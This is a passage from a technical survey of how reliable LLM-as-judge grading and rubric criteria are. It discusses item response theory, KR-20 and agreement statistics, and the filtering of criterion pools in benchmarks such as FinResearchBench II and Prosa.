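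Chen and colleagues' algorithm adds criteria one at a time, favouring those that are informative at quality levels the set does not yet cover. To test it, they split the criteria at random into two halves, selected from one half, and compared the resulting ranking of systems with a ranking from the other. On financial decision-support tasks, with 15 systems and three judges, the algorithm needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, while random selection needed 131. On tasks about reasoning from evidence, the figures were 28 and 51. The random draws already excluded constant criteria, so these reductions go beyond what a plain variance filter achieves.

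These gains may not come from separating discrimination from difficulty. Chen and colleagues compared the two-parameter model with a simpler one that gives all criteria the same discrimination. The simpler model did better on standard measures of fit, which penalise extra parameters, in five of six sets of responses, and the measures disagreed on the sixth. When discriminations are equal, the most informative criteria are those with difficulties near the middle of the systems' abilities, and these also tend to have pass rates near one half. The comparison doesn't include ranking criteria by plain variance, which would have been a natural alternative. Chen and colleagues say that on small leaderboards the defensible gains come from targeting difficulty and covering the range, rather than from precise estimates of discrimination.

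The selection also depends on which systems take part. Chen and colleagues counted how many of 843 criteria would distinguish at least two systems in random subsets of different sizes. The share was 31% with two systems, 57% with four and 83% with twelve. More than half of the criteria would therefore look constant in a typical comparison of two systems but not in one of twelve. Requiring unanimous judges has the opposite effect, because each added system gives the judges another chance to disagree, so fewer criteria pass. For the same set of criteria, the share passing both filters peaked at four systems and then fell.

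Strict filtering did the most harm on high-risk tasks. On one set of these, with six systems and four judges, requiring both unanimity and non-zero variance left no criteria. For safety-critical requests, Chen and colleagues suggest minimising the expected loss from undetected violations instead. That is the right quantity to minimise for the chicken criterion. They did not test this approach, because the benchmarks they used do not specify the loss from each violation.

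### Difficulty that follows the model in training

A model's replies change during training, so a difficulty estimated at the start soon goes out of date. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates difficulty as training proceeds. At each step, the model writes eight replies to a prompt, and a judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on every criterion for each reply. A small network predicts a and b for each criterion from the prompt and the criterion's wording. The method then finds the quality value that best explains each reply's full set of verdicts and uses it as the reward in place of a weighted sum. It then adjusts the network to fit the new verdicts better.

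The researchers replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape, so that passing a hard criterion earns more than passing an easy one with the same discrimination, a. Under the logistic curve the two earn the same, because two replies' rewards are ordered only by the total discrimination of the criteria each one passes. With the normal curve, information becomes a²φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), where u = a(θ − b) and φ is the standard normal density. With every discrimination set to 1, the normal curve separated 83% of pairs of medical replies that had passed equal numbers of criteria, while the logistic curve separated none.

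The method assumes throughout training that quality has a mean of zero, so when the model improves, the scale moves with it and the improvement shows up partly as falling difficulties. Yazdani and colleagues plot two criteria, picked after the fact, whose predicted difficulty falls while their pass rate rises. Difficulty here means difficulty for the current model, which is useful for a training signal but differs from Wright's idea of difficulty as a fixed property of the question.

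On four datasets, training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B this way raised the average share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization. On medical and science criteria that the starting model often failed, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Two other models showed almost no overall change (−0.2 and +0.1 points), and each result comes from a single training run. Updating the network during training, rather than freezing it at the start, accounted for 0.5 points. The clearest benefit was that the researchers could judge half as many criteria. When they chose which ones to judge by how much information each provides, the model finished within 0.1 points of ordinary training with every criterion judged.

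Discrimination again contributed little. To test the network's parameters, Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. They measured how often a true pass received a higher predicted probability of passing than a true fail. The full model scored 79.5%, and a version with every discrimination fixed at 1 scored 79.4%. Estimated discriminations helped keep rewards stable when the researchers deliberately corrupted some verdicts. But in both this study and CalibratedRubric, difficulty contributes most, and discrimination is the parameter that would distinguish a trivial criterion from an unresponsive one.

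Predicting a criterion's parameters from its wording is an attempt to supply information that constant verdicts don't provide. The judge gave every reply in a group the same verdict on between 52% and 81% of criteria, and it rarely changed a verdict on a repeat. The prediction for such a criterion is based on similarly worded criteria whose verdicts did vary. It is a weak guide, because predicted and observed difficulty had rank correlations of only 0.38 to 0.48. The prediction also can't be checked for a criterion that no reply ever fails, because that criterion has no observed difficulty.

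### Measuring the judge instead of the criterion

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to language models acting as judges. They gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 four versions of the same grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. They treated the four versions as test questions and the texts or images being graded as test takers.

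Most of the scores run over several levels, so the researchers use the graded response model, an extension for ordered scores:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

Each of the four versions of the prompt has its own discrimination α and a threshold β_k for each score level k above the lowest. All four versions share one quality θ for each text. With only two score levels, the model reduces to the two-parameter model.

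Choi and colleagues compute two consistency checks from the fitted model. The first measures how much the spread of quality within each score level changes between prompt versions. The second is marginal reliability, the variance of the estimated qualities divided by that variance plus the average uncertainty of the estimates. They accept reliability above 0.7 and interpret lower values as a fundamental limitation of the judge.

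Score levels that a judge never uses cause the same problem as constant verdicts. If a judge gives only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, the data determine only two of the four thresholds. Choi and colleagues therefore compare judges on θ alone, since every text has a θ whichever scores the judge used. This makes the comparison possible, but it cannot show how the judge would score a text that deserved a 1.

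Reliability was lowest on a pass/fail criterion, whether a reply in a conversation is understandable. It was between 0.34 and 0.53 for all seven judges, although McDonald's omega, a conventional consistency coefficient, was 0.90 to 0.98 on the same verdicts. Reliability was 0.70 to 0.73 on another pass/fail criterion in the same benchmark, whether the reply uses a given fact. The researchers describe reliability on news summaries as consistently high, but it was only 0.55 to 0.66 for four of the seven judges on whether a summary is factually consistent with its article.

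A lopsided sample could produce such figures without any fault in the judge. Suppose the four versions always agree and pass exactly the replies whose quality is above a cut-off c. If quality is normally distributed, the verdicts account for φ(c)² / (p(1 − p)) of the variance in quality, where p is the pass rate. That is 64% when half the replies pass, 34% when 90% pass and 7% when 99% pass. The fitted curves are less steep than a strict cut-off, so the numbers won't match exactly, but a faultless judge could easily fall below 0.7 on a criterion that most replies satisfy. In the pilot behind *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, a related coefficient was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the gold verdicts, so perfect grading would also have fallen below 0.7.

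Choi and colleagues do not report how often each score occurred, so we can't tell whether skewed labels explain the low values. But one of their experiments suggests that the problem lies in the scale rather than the judges. When they replaced a three-point scale with a five-point one for three other conversation criteria, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 to 0.90–0.95, while more detailed instructions barely changed it.

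High reliability can mislead too. Choi and colleagues also tested seven judges on images, replacing two of the original models with related ones that accept images. Reliability was 0.80 to 0.96, but the scores correlated with human ratings at only −0.25 to 0.22. The θ in these fits is whatever the judge's scores have in common, which need not be the quality people care about.

### One quality and independent verdicts

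All these models assume that a single quality underlies every verdict, which can fail badly for a safety criterion. A fluent, detailed and well-organised recipe may contain one line recommending pink chicken. If such advice is as common in good recipes as in poor ones, results on the chicken criterion will be unrelated to results on the others. The criterion's fitted discrimination will then be close to zero even if the judge catches every violation, and the model will assign a working safety check as little information as the warm-tone criterion.

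The fitted discrimination could even be negative, because better systems may give more specific cooking times and so have more chances to give a dangerous one. Chen and colleagues discard such criteria as a source of noise in the ranking, which in this case would remove a criterion because strong systems fail it. They recommend a model with several qualities where one is not enough, but leave it to future work. Yazdani and colleagues limit their claims to rubrics in which every criterion becomes easier to satisfy as one shared quality rises.

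Having few systems also limits the method. Chen and colleagues call the two-parameter fit poorly conditioned with about ten systems. Three of their six sets of responses came from only six systems, and on those sets the method could separate no more than two tiers. Training runs supply many more responses, but from only one model at a time.

The models also assume local independence, meaning that once quality is known, the verdict on one criterion doesn't help predict the verdict on another. Rubrics often violate this assumption. If a developer writes the chicken criterion twice in different words, the formula doubles its information and cuts the standard error by 29%, with no new evidence. Yazdani and colleagues tested the assumption and found that quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the remaining dependence was between criteria with similar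 wording. Chen and colleagues did not run an equivalent test, so their information totals may count some evidence twice.

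## The same judge on different samples

A judge's measured reliability depends partly on the responses it grades, so the same judge can appear more or less reliable on different samples. In the main experiment of *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu tested this by computing the same statistics on a judge's verdicts and on verdicts known to be correct.

### A fallible judge and a perfect one

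Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a rubric of ten yes-or-no criteria. Each answer contained a random subset of the ten required statements, and that subset determined its gold verdicts. Zhu replaced missing statements with other sentences on the same subject 65% of the time, so a judge couldn't do well just by rewarding answers that stayed on topic.

The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of those verdicts wrong. In one case it accepted that an answer about refrigerators described the refrigerant passing through an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve.

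Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient that Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. Test makers use it to check whether the questions in a test tend to rank people in the same order. For a rubric with K criteria, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − S/V)

where S is the sum of the criteria's variances, p(1 − p), and V is the variance of the total scores. If the verdicts on different criteria are unrelated, V equals S and KR-20 is zero. If answers that pass one criterion tend to pass the others too, the totals spread further apart and KR-20 rises towards 1.

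In Zhu's sample, each statement appeared in about 55% of the answers, so the ten variances add up to about 2.47. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 for the gold verdicts is therefore about 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. The exact figure was 0.5231, compared with 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts. A judge that made no errors would have scored practically the same as this one, though a developer who saw only the 0.5223 might think the judge mediocre.

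The closeness of the match was partly luck. When Zhu added random errors to the gold verdicts at the judge's own error rates, KR-20 averaged only 0.470. The judge's real errors were clustered. Five of the 130 criteria in use accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and errors tended to fall in the same answers. Several wrong passes on one answer push up its total, which can increase the spread of totals and so raise KR-20. With usable answers to only 13 questions, the experiment also couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the two coefficients (95% interval −0.073 to 0.074).

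### Changing only the answers

Zhu simulated samples of 210 answers to see how much the choice of answers could change KR-20. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given statement, drawn from a range centred on 50%. With a range of width 0, every answer had a 50% chance. With a width of 0.8, the chances ran from 10% to 90%, so some answers were much better than others. The simulated judge had a fixed error rate. The table shows the average KR-20 over 60 simulations.

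| Width of the range | No errors | 4.72% errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

At the real judge's error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the sample of answers. The range was almost the same, 0.01 to 0.67, when Zhu gave the simulated judge the real judge's tendency to err by accepting missing statements. On the most varied sample, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowers KR-20 by just 0.04.

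The pattern follows from the width of the range, w, and the judge's error rate, e. The probabilities have a variance of w²/12. The judge's errors multiply the differences between answers by 1 − 2e, so its verdicts on two criteria have a covariance of (1 − 2e)²w²/12. Each verdict has a variance of 0.25 because half of them are passes. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation between two criteria, r = w²(1 − 2e)²/3. For ten such criteria, KR-20 is 10r/(1 + 9r).

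Width and error rate enter this formula only through the product w(1 − 2e). That product is 0.48 both for a judge that errs 10% of the time on a sample of width 0.6 (0.6 × 0.8) and for one that errs 20% of the time on a sample of width 0.8 (0.8 × 0.6). Both have an expected KR-20 of 0.45, so a developer could not tell the two judges apart by KR-20 alone, even with unlimited data.

In the simulation, each criterion passes half the time at every sample width, so it always has the largest variance a yes-or-no criterion can have. Widening the sample changes only how the passes are distributed, from evenly mixed across the answers to concentrated in the better ones. On the narrowest sample, even a perfect judge gets a KR-20 of zero, although none of the criteria is trivial.

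### Computing statistics on gold verdicts

Zhu recommends also computing every reliability statistic on the gold verdicts, and calls the result the "gold-computed null". An error-free judge would get this value on the same responses, so a similar value from the actual judge is not evidence of a fault in that judge.

This check exposed problems with two other statistics. Both were higher for the judge than for the gold verdicts, even though a perfect judge would give the gold verdicts. With a pass mark of five out of ten criteria, the judge's overall decisions matched the gold decisions for 92.8% of answers. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which treats the ten criteria as a sample from a larger pool of possible criteria, was 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the gold verdicts. The dependability index, which is based on squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the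 gold verdicts.

The judge's leniency explains its higher dependability, because the index increases as the average score moves away from the pass mark. The correct average was about 5.5 criteria, but the judge's was about 6.0, which is further from a pass mark of five. With a pass mark of seven, the same leniency brings the average closer to the pass mark, and the judge's index is 0.61, lower than the 0.67 for the gold verdicts.

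The judge's error rates against gold do describe the judge. It accepted 10.4% of the missing statements but rejected only 0.1% of those present. The overall error rate of 4.72% combines the two, and it is this high only because about 45% of the statements were missing. If both rates held on a sample with 1% of the statements missing, the judge would be wrong on only about 0.2% of verdicts, even though it would still accept about one in ten missing statements.

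The experiment used one judge, which graded each answer once, and the unusable outputs removed two of the 15 questions entirely. Counting every unusable verdict as an error would raise the error rate to 18.3%. The required statements also appeared word for word in the answers, so the task was closer to finding a sentence than to assessing an argument, and a realistic rubric would probably produce more errors. The numbers may differ for other judges, but the algebra behind KR-20 still applies.

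Zhu also did not measure how much variance the judge itself contributes, but proposes doing so by having it grade the same answers under several wordings of the instructions. Repeating one wording is not enough, because a judge could give identical verdicts every time and still change many of them when the wording changed. Even three wordings would give an imprecise estimate. In simulations of such a judge, the estimated reliability of a single wording averaged 0.865, but the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

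### When low reliability looks like incapacity

Zhu acknowledges that Choi and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, but objects to their conclusion that a marginal reliability below 0.7 means that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". A sample of similar texts lowers marginal reliability for any judge because of range restriction.

Choi and colleagues' own results support the objection. All seven of their language-model judges rated coherence in three collections of texts.

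| Marginal reliability for coherence | News summaries | Conversations | Replies to user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Range for all seven judges | 0.84–0.94 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.40–0.68 |

At a threshold of 0.7, every judge counts as able to assess coherence in summaries and conversations, but none does for replies to users. It seems more likely that the replies differed little in coherence than that seven judges from four model families all lacked the same ability. The comparison can't confirm this, because the collections also used different prompts.

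The same caution applies to claims about signal and noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated two judges' gradings 50 times on 29 questions. The intraclass correlation, here the share of variance in single scores that comes from differences between responses, was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. For the two judges together, 55.3% of the variance was between questions and 44.7% was noise from repeated grading, which the study describes as almost as much noise as signal.

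That ratio holds only for those 29 questions. With the same noise, the signal's share would be 71% if the variance between questions doubled and 38% if it halved. The study also attributes all the variance between questions to real differences in quality, but a bias towards long answers, like that of Kishore's artificial judges, would also contribute to that variance. The comparison between the judges is more robust, since both graded the same responses.

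Noise can be measured without dividing it by the spread of scores, but whether it matters depends on what a developer wants to compare. For *MÖVE*, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These widths are small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. The judge was therefore consistent enough to sort models into broad tiers but not to rank them precisely.

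### Repeated verdicts on varying criteria

Yazdani and colleagues, who used item response theory to compute training rewards, also tested how consistent their judge's verdicts were. GPT-5.5 independently judged the same combinations of prompt, reply and criterion three times. The researchers reported the level of agreement for all criteria, and separately for "uncertain" criteria, meaning those that between 10% and 90% of 48 replies passed.

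| Dataset | Agreement, all criteria | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement, uncertain criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 94.6% | 0.88 | 0.90 | 90.5% |
| Science | 95.0% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 90.3% |
| RaR Science | 95.2% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 86.0% |

On the uncertain criteria, the judge was least steady on RaR Science. Disagreement on that dataset nearly triples, from 4.8% across all criteria to 14.0% on the uncertain ones, while on the other two datasets it roughly doubles. The overall figures suggest that the judge was about equally steady on all three datasets, and slightly steadier on RaR Science, because they include criteria that nearly every reply passes or fails.

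Some of this rise is built into the definition, because a judge that flips back and forth on a criterion produces a pass rate in the middle. The uncertain group therefore includes criteria that are there only because the judge is inconsistent, as well as criteria on which the replies really differ. But uncertain criteria most affect which reply gets a higher reward, so their agreement rate is more relevant to training.

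The high kappas pool many criteria, so they don't show that the judge could tell good replies from bad on each one. Suppose every reply passes the same half of the criteria and fails the other half. Two runs of the judge would agree completely and the pooled kappa would be 1, even though no criterion distinguishes between replies. Pooled kappa corrects for an overall imbalance between passes and fails, but not for imbalances within individual criteria that cancel out when pooled.

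A larger test in the same study directly compares one judge on two samples. The researchers counted how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three. On the RubricBench dataset, this happened for 1.54% of verdicts when the model Qwen3.5-2B had written the replies and 0.34% when Qwen3.5-4B had, so the judge appeared more than four times as steady on the second set.

The breakdown by verdict suggests why. The published rates imply that the majority gave the same verdict for about 93% of the second set, compared with about half of the first. When the majority gave the verdict that was rarer in the second set, single verdicts differed from it 2.35% of the time in that set and 1.64% of the time in the first. So the judge was less steady on that verdict in the second set, even though it looked steadiest there overall.

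Pass rates show a similar pattern. Yazdani and colleagues compared each criterion's pass rate in two separate groups of eight replies from the same model. The two groups' pass rates had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.96 across all criteria but only 0.71 to 0.72 across uncertain ones. For more than a quarter of the uncertain criteria, the majority verdict differed between the two groups. A developer who drops criteria after seeing eight replies will make many of those decisions by chance.

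### More agreement without more accuracy

Developers often treat disagreement between judges as a sign that a criterion is unclear. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing such criteria makes judges more accurate as well as more likely to agree. They used five judges from three companies and made 129,770 requests.

The researchers split each rubric into small criteria and identified the ones the judges disagreed on most in a development sample. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five judges, then rewrote these criteria, adding examples where the sample had clear ones. It never saw human ratings. As a control, the researchers had it rewrite an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

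On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the control criteria barely changed it, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the rank correlation between the judges' scores and the experts' ratings did not improve, changing by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither agreement between judges nor agreement with humans changed enough to meet the thresholds the researchers had set in advance. The medical test was weak, however, because the rewritten criteria affected only 15% of the items.

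An unclear criterion can have more than one reasonable reading, and a model given only the judges' disagreement can't determine which one the experts meant. "Suits a beginner" could mean that a recipe has few steps or that it explains every technique. If the criterion is rewritten to require few steps, the judges may all agree, but an expert who meant the other reading will disagree with them. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria and a small number of human labels to decide what they should mean.

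Changes in repeat noise did not match changes in disagreement between judges either. After the rubrics were rewritten, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores to a summary 11.3% of the time, up from 8.6%, while the rate for GPT-6 Luna fell from 24.6% to 21.4%. The dataset made a larger difference than the rewriting. With the original rubrics, GPT-6 Luna's rate was 24.6% on summaries but 8.6% on medical conversations. Summaries were scored on a five-point scale and medical conversations on yes-or-no criteria, so the judge also had more ways to give a summary a different score on a second run.

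While preparing the experiment, Han and Kim found that both judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, made the same obvious error. One criterion passes a reply only if it does not ask the user for more information, but both judges passed a constructed reply made up only of questions. Claude's explanation was correct that the reply failed the requirement, but its verdict was still a pass.

### Disagreement about good writing

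*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) argues that judges often agree because they respond to the same surface features, such as formatting and a confident tone. Three judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, graded 32 models on 100 writing tasks. They did this at 11 settings of temperature, which controls randomness, giving 105,600 gradings.

The judges ranked the models almost identically by average score, with a correlation of 0.99. In the same gradings, their scores for individual pieces of writing had a correlation of only 0.72, and the intraclass correlation, which also falls when one judge is stricter than another, was 0.67. Agreement was higher on the averages because averaging over 100 tasks removes most of the noise, and because the 32 models ranged from barely coherent to very capable, so their averages were far apart. A training reward requires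 judges to agree on single responses, and agreement on a leaderboard is poor evidence that they do.

Across the 32 models, the judges agreed less about the better ones, with a correlation of −0.51 between average score and agreement. Song and colleagues infer that surface features are enough to identify bad writing but not to rank good writing. Range restriction is another possible explanation, because strong models may produce work of more even quality. The weakest model's results suggest that range restriction plays some part. Its average score was 1.22 on a scale that starts at 1, so the judges must have given it very low marks almost every time, yet the correlation between them was among the lowest, at 0.60. The researchers say the judges disagreed about how to penalise its incoherent output, but scores that close to the minimum leave little room for disagreement.

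Their best evidence of shared error is a single case. The task was to write an investment pitch for an education company in China, and the response proposed a for-profit school tutoring business. The judges scored it above 9 out of 10, even though China had banned such businesses in 2021. The researchers then prompted each judge to recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before grading. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7 and Claude gave it 6.5, but Gemini still gave it 9.9.

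Prompting judges in this way lowered their agreement by 21% to 34% on the writing of two strong models. Judges with different rubrics are partly grading different things, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier agreement was superficial. In a related comparison, agreement was 0.24 when each judge wrote its own rubric and 0.62 when the judges shared just five headings, such as content and style. Song and colleagues conclude that most agreement between judges comes from the structure of the rubric. But a rubric is supposed to make judges grade the same things, so the increase isn't necessarily artificial. The study had no human ratings, and the researchers accept that they can't say which scores were more accurate.

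### Shared errors and missing violations

Judges can agree almost perfectly because they share an error or because the sample contains no cases that trigger the criterion. The investment pitch contained a serious fault, and a gold verdict would have shown that the judges were wrong. Gold verdicts on the safe recipe replies would only have confirmed the judges' verdicts, because those replies contained no fault.

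The remedies differ as well. Adding dangerous replies fixes a sample that has none, but it won't reduce the agreement between judges that all overlook the same kind of danger. In that case the developer needs gold verdicts on those replies, or a judge that doesn't overlook that kind of danger.

The two problems are hardest to detect when they occur together. Suppose 1% of recipe replies give dangerous advice about chicken, and a fifth of those describe the meat as "blushing" instead of "pink", which leads every judge on a panel to miss the danger. Such replies make up one in 500, so a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of containing none. The panel could then match experts on every verdict in the sample and still miss a fifth of the dangerous replies in use.

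## Rubric pools filtered and weighted by variance

Language models can write criteria far faster than experts can check them, so developers with a large pool of generated criteria often sort it using only the judge's verdicts. Some drop the criteria whose verdicts vary too much, others drop those whose verdicts hardly vary, and a few use the variance to set each criterion's weight.

### A stability test and a deletion test

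AgentEval, a 2024 framework for evaluating applications built on language models, was an early attempt at such sorting. In the version Arabzadeh and colleagues tried on household chores, one model proposed criteria and a second scored responses on them, but nothing checked the criteria. *Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) added a verifier that applies two tests.

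The first test measures how much a criterion's scores vary when the same solution is scored repeatedly. GPT-4 scored solutions to 120 competition mathematics problems in 50 runs, on criteria such as clarity and completeness, with levels from 0 to 2. The verifier calculates the coefficient of variation of each solution's repeated scores, averages it over the solutions, and drops the criterion if the average exceeds a threshold that the developer chooses. The averages settled after about 18 runs, and nearly all were around or below 0.5, which the researchers consider relatively small. But if the mean score is 1, a coefficient of 0.5 could mean that a quarter of the repeated scores are 0 or 2. The coding of the levels affects the coefficient here too, because the researchers' longer list of criteria gives a "trusted" solution 0 for reliability and a "distrusted" one 2.

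A judge that gave every solution full marks would pass this test with a perfect coefficient of 0, but the second test can detect such a judge. The researchers deleted 25% of the sentences from each solution at random and had GPT-4 score the damaged versions. The verifier drops a criterion if the damaged solutions score at least as high as the intact ones. Ideally, experts would supply pairs of solutions in which one is clearly better, but such pairs rarely exist for a new application, and deleting sentences is an easy way to create them. GPT-4 gave the damaged solutions lower scores on most criteria, including clarity and completeness.

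One criterion, "error analysis", is how well a solution identifies possible mistakes. Its scores changed noticeably from run to run, and unlike on the other criteria, correct solutions did not consistently score higher than incorrect ones. Arabzadeh and colleagues conclude that either the criterion is unclear or GPT-4 cannot score it, and they recommend changing or removing it. The unstable scores are better evidence for this than the lack of a consistent gap between correct and incorrect solutions, because a correct solution doesn't need to discuss mistakes.

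Scores for "task understanding" were steady but barely separated successful chores from failed ones. Such scores could pass a stability test, so the verifier also needs the second test.

The deletion test can also reject useful criteria. A safe recipe with a quarter of its sentences missing usually still contains no dangerous advice, so a careful judge would pass both versions on "never advises serving chicken pink", and the verifier would drop the criterion. Similarly, the researchers' mathematics list includes "problem level", the difficulty of the problem itself, which doesn't change when sentences are deleted from the solution. They acknowledge that a criterion that fails their tests isn't necessarily bad, and suggest that the judge may be unable to score it reliably. A criterion could also fail because deleting sentences didn't change the quality it measures, even if the judge scores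 it reliably.

### How far unanimous judges can be trusted

*FinResearchBench II* applies its tests to a much larger pool. Its 104 queries came from users of a financial research service, and ten commercial products each wrote a report for every query. Language models generated 14,450 candidate criteria from these reports, about 139 per query. Three judges agree about every report on about 35 criteria per query, and 25 remain after dropping those that give every report the same result.

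The benchmark is good evidence that unanimous verdicts are usually right. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, gave verdicts on 4,052 combinations of criterion and report. The three judges were unanimous on 3,436 of these, and the analysts were also unanimous on 2,867 of the 3,436. On those 2,867, the two panels gave the same verdict 98.67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.97. Together these figures imply a split between passes and fails of roughly 55 to 45, so the high agreement doesn't come from a one-sided sample.

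The 98.67% excludes the 569 cases, one in six of the judges' unanimous verdicts, on which the analysts were split. These analysts had long experience, so the judges' unanimity may reflect a shared reading of a debatable requirement. Where at least one panel was split, the two majorities agreed only about 70% of the time, judging by the published figures. But individual judges agreed with individual analysts slightly more often than the analysts agreed with each other (84.8% against 81.1%), so the judges predicted an analyst's opinion at least as well as another analyst would.

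Requiring unanimity on ten reports also favours criteria with few borderline reports. If a criterion splits the judges on 2% of reports, it has an 82% chance of passing all ten. If it splits them on 10%, the chance is 35%. A criterion that every report plainly meets has no borderline reports, so the filter favours it. This helps explain why 29% of the 3,687 surviving criteria were constant.

Chance also affects which criteria the filter keeps. When the researchers ran one judge three times on a sample of reports, with all the criteria for a query in one prompt, 9.0% of its verdicts changed at least once. The rate was 6.9% for criteria about following instructions and 10.0% for criteria about insight. The filter keeps a criterion only if its three verdicts match on each of ten reports, so a second run would probably keep a somewhat different set.

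### What removing constant criteria changes

Of the 1,087 constant criteria, 1,056 were always "yes" and only 31 were always "no". *FinResearchBench II* attributes the imbalance to language models' tendency to write broad requirements that many reports satisfy. The models also wrote the criteria from the reports, so they were unlikely to mention anything that all ten reports lacked.

Removing the constant criteria left the ranking of products unchanged but widened the gap between the best and worst from 25.63 to 36.35 percentage points. The researchers describe this as an increase in the benchmark's discriminative range.

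| | All 3,687 criteria | 2,600 varying criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi (first) | 2,579 passes, 69.95% | 1,523 passes, 58.58% |
| Perplexity (last) | 1,634 passes, 44.32% | 578 passes, 22.23% |
| Gap | 945 passes, 25.63 points | 945 passes, 36.35 points |

Every product loses the same 1,056 passes, so the order cannot change and the gap remains 945 passes. The denominator falls from 3,687 to 2,600, so the gap in percentage points grows by a factor of 1.42. The gap between any two neighbours grows by the same factor, but so does its random error, so the benchmark distinguishes them no better than before. The new scores are easier to read and take less computation, which are good reasons to remove the constant criteria from a leaderboard but not evidence that those criteria were defective.

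In a more informative check, the researchers chose criteria using only seven of the ten products and then ranked all ten, repeating this for all 120 possible sets of seven. The rank correlation with the original ranking averaged 0.978 and was never below 0.891. Dropping any one of the three judges gave a correlation of 0.988. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which products or judges were used for the filtering. These checks don't show that the 1,056 criteria would stay constant if a much worse product were added. A product that failed many of them would look better on the filtered list than it should.

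### Prosa's separate filters

*Prosa*, the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, records the reason for each removal. Malaquias Junior and colleagues started with 12,920 criteria for 1,000 conversations and had three judges apply them to responses from 16 models. They then applied four filters to the criteria:

| Label | Reason for removal |
|---|---|
| Trivial | All 16 models pass, by majority vote of the judges |
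| Impossible | All 16 models fail, by majority vote |
| Misaligned | The two best models fail and the worst passes |
| Unstable | GPT-4.1's verdict on one model's response changes over three runs |

The filters removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%, and left 19 conversations with none. The researchers report only the filters' combined effects. The three judges agreed on the positions of 14 of the 16 models before filtering and all 16 afterward. The average gap between neighbouring models rose by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points, and the gap between the best and worst models rose from 33.3 to 48.9 points.

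The last two results are the same finding, because the average gap between 16 ranked models is the total spread divided by 15. Most of the increase again comes from dividing by fewer criteria. If all 4,512 removed criteria had been constant, the spread would have grown by 54%, more than it actually did. The best model's lead over the worst shrank from about 4,300 criteria passed to about 4,110, so the filters must have removed some criteria that favoured the better models. These were probably unstable criteria rather than misaligned ones, which the worst model passes and the best fails.

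The improved agreement on ranks must come from the other filters, or from "trivial" criteria on which one judge was outvoted. Removing criteria that every judge passes for every model subtracts the same amount from every score, so it can't change the ranks. Only two positions changed, so the evidence for either explanation is weak.

Judges also agreed unusually often on the criteria that *Prosa* removed. Unanimous verdicts fell from 87.6% to 83.8% after the removal, which implies that about 95% of verdicts on those criteria had been unanimous. A developer who selected criteria only by agreement between judges would have favoured many of them.

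Each label has a weakness. The stability check uses only one response per criterion, from Qwen3-30B. If that response clearly passes or fails, the check can't show whether the judge wavers on less obvious ones. The misaligned filter is based on the assumption that better models do better on every criterion, so the criteria it keeps agree more closely with the existing ranking. If the two best recipe assistants sometimes gave risky roasting times while the worst said only to cook the chicken thoroughly, this filter could remove the criterion that exposed the problem.

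The researchers also froze the filters' results so that anyone can test a new model cheaply. This keeps scores comparable, but a seventeenth model is never graded on the criteria that the first sixteen all passed, so failing one of them would not change its score.

### Weighting by the inverse of the covariance

Filters give every criterion a weight of one or zero. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method developed at Meta that instead calculates each criterion's weight from how its verdicts vary.

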